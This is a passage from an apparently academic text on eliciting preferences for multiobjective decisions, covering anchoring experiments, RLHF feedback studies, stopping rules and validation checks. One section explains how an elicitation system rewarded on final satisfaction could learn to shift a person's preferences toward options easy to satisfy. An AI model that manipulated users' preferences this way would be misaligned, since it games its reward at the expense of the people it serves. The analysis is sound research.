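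The question format alone can therefore change the result of an elicitation. If someone's choices imply a weight of 0.7 on speed and their matching answers imply 0.55, the software will recommend P1 when it uses choice questions and P2 when it uses matching questions.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings. They listed thirteen possible objections and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted. Reversals alone do not prove that people had no preference to report, however. Choosing and pricing can both measure a real preference and still disagree if one is less accurate. In one careful study, most of the reversals came from people overpricing the bet with a small chance of a large prize, as they would if pricing were the less accurate measure.

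### Discovery through practice

Plott (1996) defended the idea of stable preferences in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* by proposing the discovered preference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people make biased and erratic choices when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough practice and good enough incentives, their choices should come to reflect coherent preferences that they had all along.

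Some evidence supports this. Slovic cites two studies in which preference reversals disappeared in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But people who lose money whenever they contradict themselves have a reason to become consistent regardless of what they prefer.

The two views make different predictions about a long elicitation:

| | If people discover preferences | If people construct them |
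|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | become more consistent | become more consistent, because earlier answers guide later ones |
| Influence of the first option shown | fades | can last |
| Choices and matching answers | come to agree | may stay apart |
| Sessions with different starting points | end at the same solution | may end at different ones |

An ordinary session has one starting point and one format, so it provides evidence only on the first row, where the predictions are the same. The car buyer who learns on test drives that trunk space matters is plausibly discovering a preference. The growing consistency that Spicer and colleagues observed may instead have come from habit.

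### An arbitrary number followed by orderly answers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether an irrelevant number could set the level of a series of valuations. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a computer keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a real sale could follow.

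Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But nearly everyone valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the offers is arbitrary but the differences between products make sense.

Their explanation is that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine, so nothing determines whether they would accept an offer at $25. Once they accept, that choice sets a precedent, and they will certainly accept the better wine at the same price.

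Further experiments used an unpleasant sound, which has no market price for people to remember. After hearing a sample, 132 participants named the payment they would need to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, and priced each duration three times. The average was 40 cents among those first asked about a payment of 10 cents, 60 cents among those first asked about 50 cents, and 44 cents among those given no suggested amount. All three groups wanted more for longer sounds, and their prices rose in similar proportions. The gap between the groups did not shrink significantly over the nine trials.

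That is evidence against discovery, because the participants knew exactly what they were pricing, but it is not conclusive, since nine trials in under half an hour is not much practice. In an auction, bids within each group of six to eight people moved closer together, but the groups that had started with different suggestions did not converge, so the market seems to have spread the arbitrary values instead of correcting them.

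In another experiment, 44 students priced three different sounds, with a new suggested price before each one. The suggested prices rose for one group and fell for the other.

| Sound | Average price after suggestions of 10, 50 and 90 cents | Average price after suggestions of 90, 50 and 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 33.5 cents | 72.8 cents |
| Second | 43.5 cents | 63.2 cents |
| Third | 45.3 cents | 63.1 cents |

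By the third sound, both groups had seen the same three numbers. The most recent one should have pushed the first group higher, but that group still asked for less. The later numbers narrowed the gap from 39 cents to 18 but did not cancel the effect of the first. An opposite anchor may therefore work better before the first answer than after it.

In an experiment with 90 students, the arbitrary number changed the price they put on the sound but had no detectable effect on where they ranked it for annoyance among events such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. This result is more encouraging for methods that use comparisons, because something about their reaction to the sound was stable.

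### Why consistent answers are not proof

In the robot example, an arbitrary first choice can lead to answers that pass every consistency check. Suppose a decision-maker would accept any weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.6. The software first offers P2 and P3, whose switching point is 0.5, so the person's values do not settle the choice. If the layout makes P3 look slightly better, they might pick it, tell themselves that saving energy matters more, and apply that reason in their later answers.

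They will then pick P2 over P1 and P3 over P4, and will pick P3 again if the software repeats the first question. The software infers that their weight is between 0.375 and 0.5 and recommends P3. With the opposite layout, they would have picked P2 first and stuck with that choice, and the software would have recommended P2. Neither session contains a reversal, a cycle or a contradiction.

Consistent answers must therefore be connected somehow, but the connection could be the person's memory of the first answer. As Ariely and colleagues point out, a person who remembered every past choice and accepted transitivity would never violate it. The example also shows that construction has limits, because no layout effect of this kind would lead this person to P5, which is best only at weights below 0.333.

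### Mixed replications

Later experiments suggest that the original estimate of the effect was too large. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found no effect with a similar design, but *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports an effect in three experiments. The ratios below compare how much people given the top and bottom fifths of the arbitrary numbers would pay or, in the last row, accept.

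| Experiment | People | Source of the number | Ratio of top to bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 | social security number | 2.16 to 3.46 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, four similar products | 78 | random number from a computer | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| Yoon and colleagues, first experiment | 116 | social security number or drawn card | 1.26 to 1.86 |
| Yoon and colleagues, second experiment | 82 | drawn card | 1.26 to 2.20 |
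| Ioannidis and colleagues | 316 | rolls of a die | 1.07 |

Yoon and colleagues combine data on 30 products from five studies and estimate a correlation of 0.27 between the arbitrary number and the price. On average, each extra dollar in the number added about 23 cents to the price.

The last row comes from *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2019). Participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, and then named their lowest selling price. Each extra euro in the rolled price raised the lowest selling price by only 2 cents (95% confidence interval −10 to 14 cents). The interval excludes an effect as large as 23 cents, although the effect on selling prices for one wine may differ from the effect on buying prices for many products.

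Ioannidis and colleagues also compared 19 studies that used real payments and concluded that arbitrary numbers affect valuations only when people can mistake them for information. That is plausible for social security numbers, which 34% of participants in one earlier experiment considered informative. However, the evidence on plainly random numbers came from only two papers, their own and the 2012 failure to replicate. Yoon and colleagues found no difference between social security numbers and drawn cards, but Ioannidis and colleagues object that the instructions in that study left people unsure whether the cards were related to the price.

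Yoon and colleagues offer another explanation for part of the 2012 result. The arbitrary numbers ran from 0 to 99, and they had more effect when a larger share of people's valuations fell between $25 and $75. That share was smallest on average in the 2012 study. A mismatch between the numbers and the valuations explains the wine result less easily, because people valued the wine at about €6, well within the range of the die.

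Elicitation software is likely to produce this effect even if people are following a hint, because the first solution on the screen rarely looks random and a decision-maker can reasonably treat it as a hint about what is sensible. But in that case the shift is weaker evidence that people had no preference, since someone with a real but uncertain preference would also take advice.

### Changing the answers used to train AI

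In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, and a program uses a formula to infer from their answers what to reward. Researchers usually look for a formula that matches how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to get people to answer the way a given formula assumes they do.

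Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers compared these answers with two formulas. One assumes people prefer the route with the higher score so far. The other assumes they prefer the route that falls less far short of the best possible play, which in this game is the one from which the van can still reach the higher final score. The table gives the share of answers that matched each formula, without and with the researchers' influence.

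| Form of influence | People per group | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant scores | 39–43 | 48.6% to 75.3% | 55.9% to 75.8% |
| Training people to use the formula | 10 | 53.7% to 75.5% | 68.8% to 75.4% |
| Training in one game, comparing routes in another | 10 | 60.0% to 86.3% | 72.9% to 72.6% |
| Changing only the question | 9 | 54.8% to 65.2% | 69.9% to 68.7% |

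Displaying the scores had the clearest effect, and the researchers did not tell anyone to use them. Changing "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with the first formula by about 10 points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no measurable effect on agreement with the second formula. The significance tests for the small groups treat hundreds of answers from nine or ten people as separate, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

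The training results need more caution. The trained groups also answered a different question, such as which path had the highest score so far, while the control group said which path it preferred. Part of the increase therefore reflects how well people can answer a factual question. Those trained to use the score so far rated their agreement with that rule at an average of only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always).

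The researchers observed changes in people's answers but assumed that their underlying values stayed the same. That assumption is reasonable because the researchers had taught everyone what each event in the game was worth. People buying a robot aren't given a list of values like this. Training them to add up weighted scores would make their answers fit a linear formula, but it could also teach them to ignore the benefit of a robot finishing a shift without recharging.

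Better agreement with a formula also did not always produce a better system. People trained to use the score so far gave answers that led to poor learned rewards under that formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this partly to some kinds of route pairs being missing, and adding artificial answers for such pairs improved the results.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first check whether answers express preferences at all. They borrow the idea of non-attitudes from political science. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same survey question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative. On this account, a preference is more likely to be genuine if it stays the same over time and across wordings, predicts behaviour and fits the person's related attitudes.

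The data behind that argument are limited. In one set of ratings, a person scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another set, ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of 281 comparisons, and by 15 or less in 70.8%. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 57% of 44 cases as non-attitudes, but they had selected those cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the figure does not mean that most human feedback consists of non-attitudes.

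Their tests help identify answers that deserve little weight. Passing the test of stability over time proves less, because an arbitrary first answer can also be stable. Changing the wording or format is a stronger test.

### When a system gains by changing the person

So far, researchers or accidents of design have influenced people's preferences, but software could also learn to do this. Suppose a company trains an elicitation program to maximize people's satisfaction with the final robot, judged by their preferences at the end of the session.

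A person with a weight of 0.6 on speed gets a utility of 0.65 from P2, and no other robot gives them more. If the program could lower that weight to 0.1, it could recommend P5, which would then have a utility of 0.865. The program's score would rise by 0.215, even though P5 ranks last under the person's original weight, with a utility of only 0.44.

The program can do this without a plan. If it tries different screens on many people and keeps those that lead to higher ratings, it will favour any screen that moves people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. A program rewarded for predicting answers has a similar incentive. Moving a person's weight from 0.6 to 0.1 widens the best robot's lead from 0.03 (P2 over P1) to 0.07 (P5 over the next best), which makes the person's choice easier to predict.

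This is a deduction from the scoring rule, not an observation of real elicitation software. The methods described earlier choose queries for the information they give about a fixed weight, so these methods do not reward such changes. The incentive appears when designers train the system on the outcome of the whole session.

The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Scoring the outcome by the person's original weight removes the reward for persuasion, but it also penalizes a program that shows them information about the two chargers. Rewarding only the response to the current screen makes persuasion over many screens less rewarding, but small influences can still add up. A better standard would be the preference the person would have reached without improper influence, but nobody can observe it, and people disagree about which influences are improper.

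### Which preference should count

Suppose the decision-maker's first answers imply a weight of 0.6 on speed, which makes P2 the best robot. After an hour of questions and the news about the chargers, their answers imply a weight of 0.35, which makes P4 the best.

The software has had little chance to influence a person's first answers, which is valuable protection if whoever runs it has a stake in the outcome. But people know least when they give these answers, and the experiments with sounds suggest that an arbitrary number influences the first valuation most.

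A person's last answers draw on everything they have learned, and they come from the person who will have to live with the robot. Following those answers also respects people's right to change their minds. The objection is that any change is acceptable under this standard, including one caused by fatigue or by a screen that made slow robots look good. The standard also rewards a program for manipulating people.

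Asking people which change they endorse on reflection could separate these cases. Once they know about both effects, they might accept that of the chargers and reject that of the screen. This lets the person decide, without assuming that every later answer is better. However, reflection is another procedure with its own wording and pressures. It may also leave conflicts unresolved, as Nielsen and Rehbeck found, or lead people to defend choices they never made, as Wu's participants did.

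A preference that survives changes in format, order and wording is the least likely to be an accident of how it was elicited. But few preferences may pass this test. The road safety respondents, for example, would have had no stable preference between the programmes, and a council would still have had to choose one. Relying on stability can also favour old habits over a new insight that the person has not yet learned to apply.

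Others reject the search for a prior preference altogether. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in 1993 that people who design surveys about the value of the environment should act "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value", not as archaeologists uncovering what is already there. On this view, the purpose of decision aiding is to help people form preferences. Someone who has never thought about slow robots needs help working out what matters, and a good process for doing so is transparent, logical and free of arbitrary influences.

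This is the most convincing account of what analysts do with unfamiliar decisions. But it implies that they have a great deal of power, because a careful process could produce a good defence of either P2 or P3. Slovic reports that the philosopher Douglas MacLean has a similar worry about medicine. A doctor who describes the options helps construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

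Stable preferences can narrow the options before the person chooses among them on reflection. If the person prefers P2 and P3 to P5 in every format, the analyst should treat that as settled and reject any process that ends at P5 without new information. The person can then choose among the remaining options after seeing how their answers changed and what they learned in between. The early answers are worth keeping mainly because they help reveal influence. If the choice between P2 and P3 still depends on the question format, either robot is a reasonable choice, and the analyst should record that the person made up their mind during the session.

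## Deciding when to stop and checking the chosen solution

*Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) lists three ways an elicitation session can end: the decision-maker finds a desirable solution, the decision-maker gets tired, or the algorithm reaches its own stopping rule. In the last case, the analyst must check that the decision-maker agrees to stop.

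Tiredness is a good reason to end a session, but it doesn't indicate whether the solution is good. Three other signals do: the software's estimate of the utility function is fairly certain, the decision-maker is satisfied, or further answers would not change the recommendation. Often only one or two of these are present.

For example, the software can recommend P2 as soon as the weight on speed is known to be between 0.5 and 0.667. A range of 0.49 to 0.51 is much narrower, but either P2 or P3 could be better within it. The software could still stop, because the two robots differ in utility by at most 0.004 in that range.

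The software can also calculate what another question is worth. In the earlier Bayesian example, the software recommended P2 after the answers P1 over P2 and P3 over P2. If it now offers P1 and P2 again, the person has a 40% chance of picking P1. That answer would change the recommendation to P1, which would then have an expected utility 0.013 higher than P2's. The other answer would leave the recommendation unchanged, so the question is worth 0.4 × 0.013, or about 0.005, in expected utility. That may justify another question if a company is buying a thousand robots, but not if it is buying only one.

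This calculation looks only one answer ahead, which can make the software stop too early. In the drift example, the method that kept all answers did not change its recommendation after six choices of P2 and one of P4, but it did after four choices of P4 in a row. It is safer to simulate several further answers at a time and stop when they rarely change the recommendation or only switch it between robots that are almost equally good.

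The software's certainty and the predicted effect of further answers both depend on the assumed formula. Each time the decision-maker who cares about recharging rejected P2, the software's certainty that P2 was best increased.

### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

*Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021) reviewed 48 published experiments. In 27 of them, the session ended when the decision-maker was satisfied. Only four stopped when the expected improvement in utility was small, and most of the rest used technical limits, such as a fixed number of generations. When a single person acted as the decision-maker, that person was often one of the researchers.

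People also tend to be satisfied quickly, after about two rounds in the Helsinki experiment. Korhonen and colleagues explain this by loss aversion, although it could also mean that the method works well. In their example with options A to D, if losses count more than 1.5 times as much as gains, no option looks better than the one the person currently holds, so the session stops immediately, whichever option it starts from.

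The same thing can happen with the robots. A decision-maker who puts a weight of 0.6 on speed, feels losses twice as strongly as gains and can see all five robots will stay at P1, P2 or P3 if they start there, and will move to P3 and stop if they start at P4 or P5. They end up with P2, the best robot for them, only if they start with it, but in every case they could truthfully say that nothing on the screen looked better. They lose at most 0.04 of utility in this example. If losses counted more than three times as much as gains, a decision-maker who started at P5 would stay there, although its utility is 0.21 lower than P2's.

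High ratings at the end of a session do not rule this out. In *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025), 37 people went through 20 rounds of design and then rated the result on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 6.00 for "I'm pleased with the final design" and 5.97 for "I believe the design is optimal for me". They could not have checked the second statement in 20 rounds, because it covers every possible design.

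The interface affects satisfaction too. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), participants were significantly more satisfied with interfaces that listed several options than with one that presented pairs. The researchers measured satisfaction separately from the utility the software had learned, which is sensible because a more pleasant interface could raise satisfaction without improving the solution.

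The user study in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* found that users' confidence in the chosen solution came mainly from a sensitivity analysis, which examines how a result changes when the inputs change. Someone who has seen what they would give up by choosing a nearby solution has more reason to be confident than someone who has seen only the final one.

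### Comparing methods with human users

Twelve of the 48 experiments that Afsar and colleagues reviewed involved several people who judged the interactive methods independently. Researchers usually asked them to rate things like ease of use and confidence in the final solution. Afsar and colleagues also list 15 properties that a good interactive method should have, including preventing people from stopping too early and not missing a solution they would have preferred. None of the experiments measured either of these two properties.

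In a later experiment, 164 economics and business students at the University of Málaga each used one of three methods to balance economic, social and environmental objectives. The methods were E-NAUTILUS, which starts from a poor solution, NIMBUS, in which the user states which objectives should improve, and the reference point method. A questionnaire covered mental effort, how well the method responded to the students' preferences, and satisfaction.

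| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 44 | 56 |
| Stopped because they had found a satisfactory solution | 78% | 91% | 71% |
| Satisfaction with own performance (1 to 7) | 5.21 | 5.49 | 4.79 |
| Effort needed (1 to 7) | 3.84 | – | 4.60 |
| Average time | 16 minutes | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Started again from the beginning | 9% | 43% | 18% |

NIMBUS users were the most satisfied with their final solution but also reported the most frustration. E-NAUTILUS users spent the most time but found the process the least tiring. The researchers suggest using a method like E-NAUTILUS to explore and one like NIMBUS to make the final choice.

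That is a reasonable reading of how the methods felt to use, but the experiment did not examine which solutions people chose. The NIMBUS users may have found better solutions, or they may just have felt more in control. Each method also had its own session, so other differences between the sessions could have affected the ratings.

Simulated users let researchers measure what these students could not report. *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures* (Yadav and Deb, 2026) proposes a machine-learned decision-maker as a common test for many methods. If researchers know a simulated user's preferences, they can calculate how far each method's solution falls short of the best one. But a simulated user will stop too early out of loss aversion only if its designers include that behaviour.

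### Predicting later choices

A stronger test of an elicited utility function is whether it predicts choices that the software did not use to estimate it. Korhonen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2012), in *Can a linear value function explain choices?*, asked people to choose between pairs of options with two objectives. Few people gave answers that all fitted a linear utility function, but after the researchers removed a suitably chosen 10% of the answers, a majority of people were consistent with one.

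Removing the answers that cause conflicts makes any formula fit better, so a good fit after removal is only weak evidence that preferences are linear. For example, the four robot statements would fit a linear function if one were removed, even though all four were true for the person who cares about recharging. A linear function also predicted choices quite well whether or not the person's answers had indicated linear preferences, which is a more useful finding.

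Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius (2017), in *Road to robust prediction of choices in deterministic MCDM*, separated estimation from prediction more clearly. Students compared apartments by size, rent, travel time to the university and travel time to a place of their choice, such as where they had a hobby. The researchers used each student's first ten choices to fit a model and the next ten to test it. They compared five methods:

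- linear weights estimated from the choices
- weights from the analytic hierarchy process, which derives them from judgments of importance
- equal weights
- logistic regression
- a lexicographic rule, which considers the most important objective first and uses the others only to break ties

The estimated linear weights had the highest success rate. The chance of predicting a choice correctly was only about 0.1 higher for students whose answers fitted a linear function than for the others. This is good evidence that a linear function is a useful first model, even for people whose answers sometimes contradict it.

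A model can predict most choices and still recommend the wrong solution. If the software estimates a weight of 0.7 for someone whose true weight is 0.6, it ranks nine of the ten pairs of robots correctly but reverses P1 and P2, so it recommends P1 instead of P2. The final check therefore has to compare the chosen solution with its closest alternatives, as well as test the model on pairs in general.

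### A checking procedure

For the first check, the software holds out a few comparisons before the session and predicts the person's answers before using them to update its estimate. Suppose the estimated weight is 0.6 and the held-out comparisons are P1 with P4, P2 with P4, and P3 with P5. With β at 20, a person with that weight would contradict at least one prediction 21% of the time, but two or more only 1.4% of the time. If their weight were 0.35, they would contradict at least two about 90% of the time.

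One wrong prediction is therefore not a concern. After two, the software should repeat those questions with the positions of the options swapped. If the answers change, the original ones were probably slips or effects of the layout. If they stay the same, the analyst should look for a change of preference or a missing objective before asking more questions under the same model.

The next check is a short second run from a different starting point, with the objectives in a different order. Five or six questions may be enough to reveal a large effect of the starting point. The check fails if the second run ends at a different solution. If the two solutions are close in utility, such as P2 and P3, chance could easily explain the difference, and the analyst should take both to the next check. If they are far apart, such as P1 and P4, the analyst should find the first tradeoff on which the runs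 disagree and ask about it again in a new layout. Agreement between the runs is encouraging, but it may only mean that the person remembers the first result.

The third check compares the chosen solution with its closest rivals and with one or two options the person rejected earlier. The screen should not show which option the software recommends or the person currently holds, because either label could make that option look better. Each pair should appear twice, with the sides swapped. If P2 is the best robot for someone with a weight of 0.6, it will beat P3 both times 48% of the time, win once 43% of the time, and lose both times 10% of the time.

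A split result against a close rival usually means the two are nearly tied, so more questions about them would help little. If the rival wins both times, the software should add those answers to its estimate and check whether the recommendation changes. It is more serious if the person now prefers an option the estimate puts far behind. They may have rejected it by mistake, or before they learned something important, such as the number of chargers at the depot. If they choose it again, the software should reopen the search and reconsider how much weight to give the older answers.

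When the stakes are high and the decision can wait, the last check is to ask again after a few days. The analyst should present the chosen solution alongside one or two rivals without saying which one the person chose. Asking "Are you still happy with P2?" would be much less informative, because most of the people in Wu's experiment accepted an answer they had not given. The check fails if the person picks something else. If they can point to new information, the analyst should add it to the problem and repeat the relevant comparisons. Otherwise, the two options may be nearly tied, or the preference may not have settled.

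Running all four checks could take 15 questions or more, almost as many as the original session. For a minor decision, the direct comparison with close rivals is probably the best check to keep, because it tests the choice the person is about to make.

### When to return a short list

Reporting two or three solutions instead of one is appropriate when repeated comparisons between the leading options give conflicting answers, or when different starting points or question formats lead to different solutions and a direct comparison does not show which is better. It also makes sense when the decision-maker may care about something the model leaves out. For example, P1, P2 and P3 are almost equally good for someone with a weight of 0.6, but they are very different robots. The model does not include noise or ease of repair, but the person can take them into account when choosing from the list.

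The list should contain only options that could reasonably be best. If the decision-maker has preferred P2 to P5 in every format, including P5 just for variety would add work and could make the other robots look better or worse by contrast. The analyst should also explain why each option is listed: P1 for its speed, P3 for its energy saving and P2 as a compromise.

A short list is less useful when a system needs one policy immediately or the person does not want to decide again. In either case, the software can recommend the solution with the smallest expected regret and mention close alternatives.
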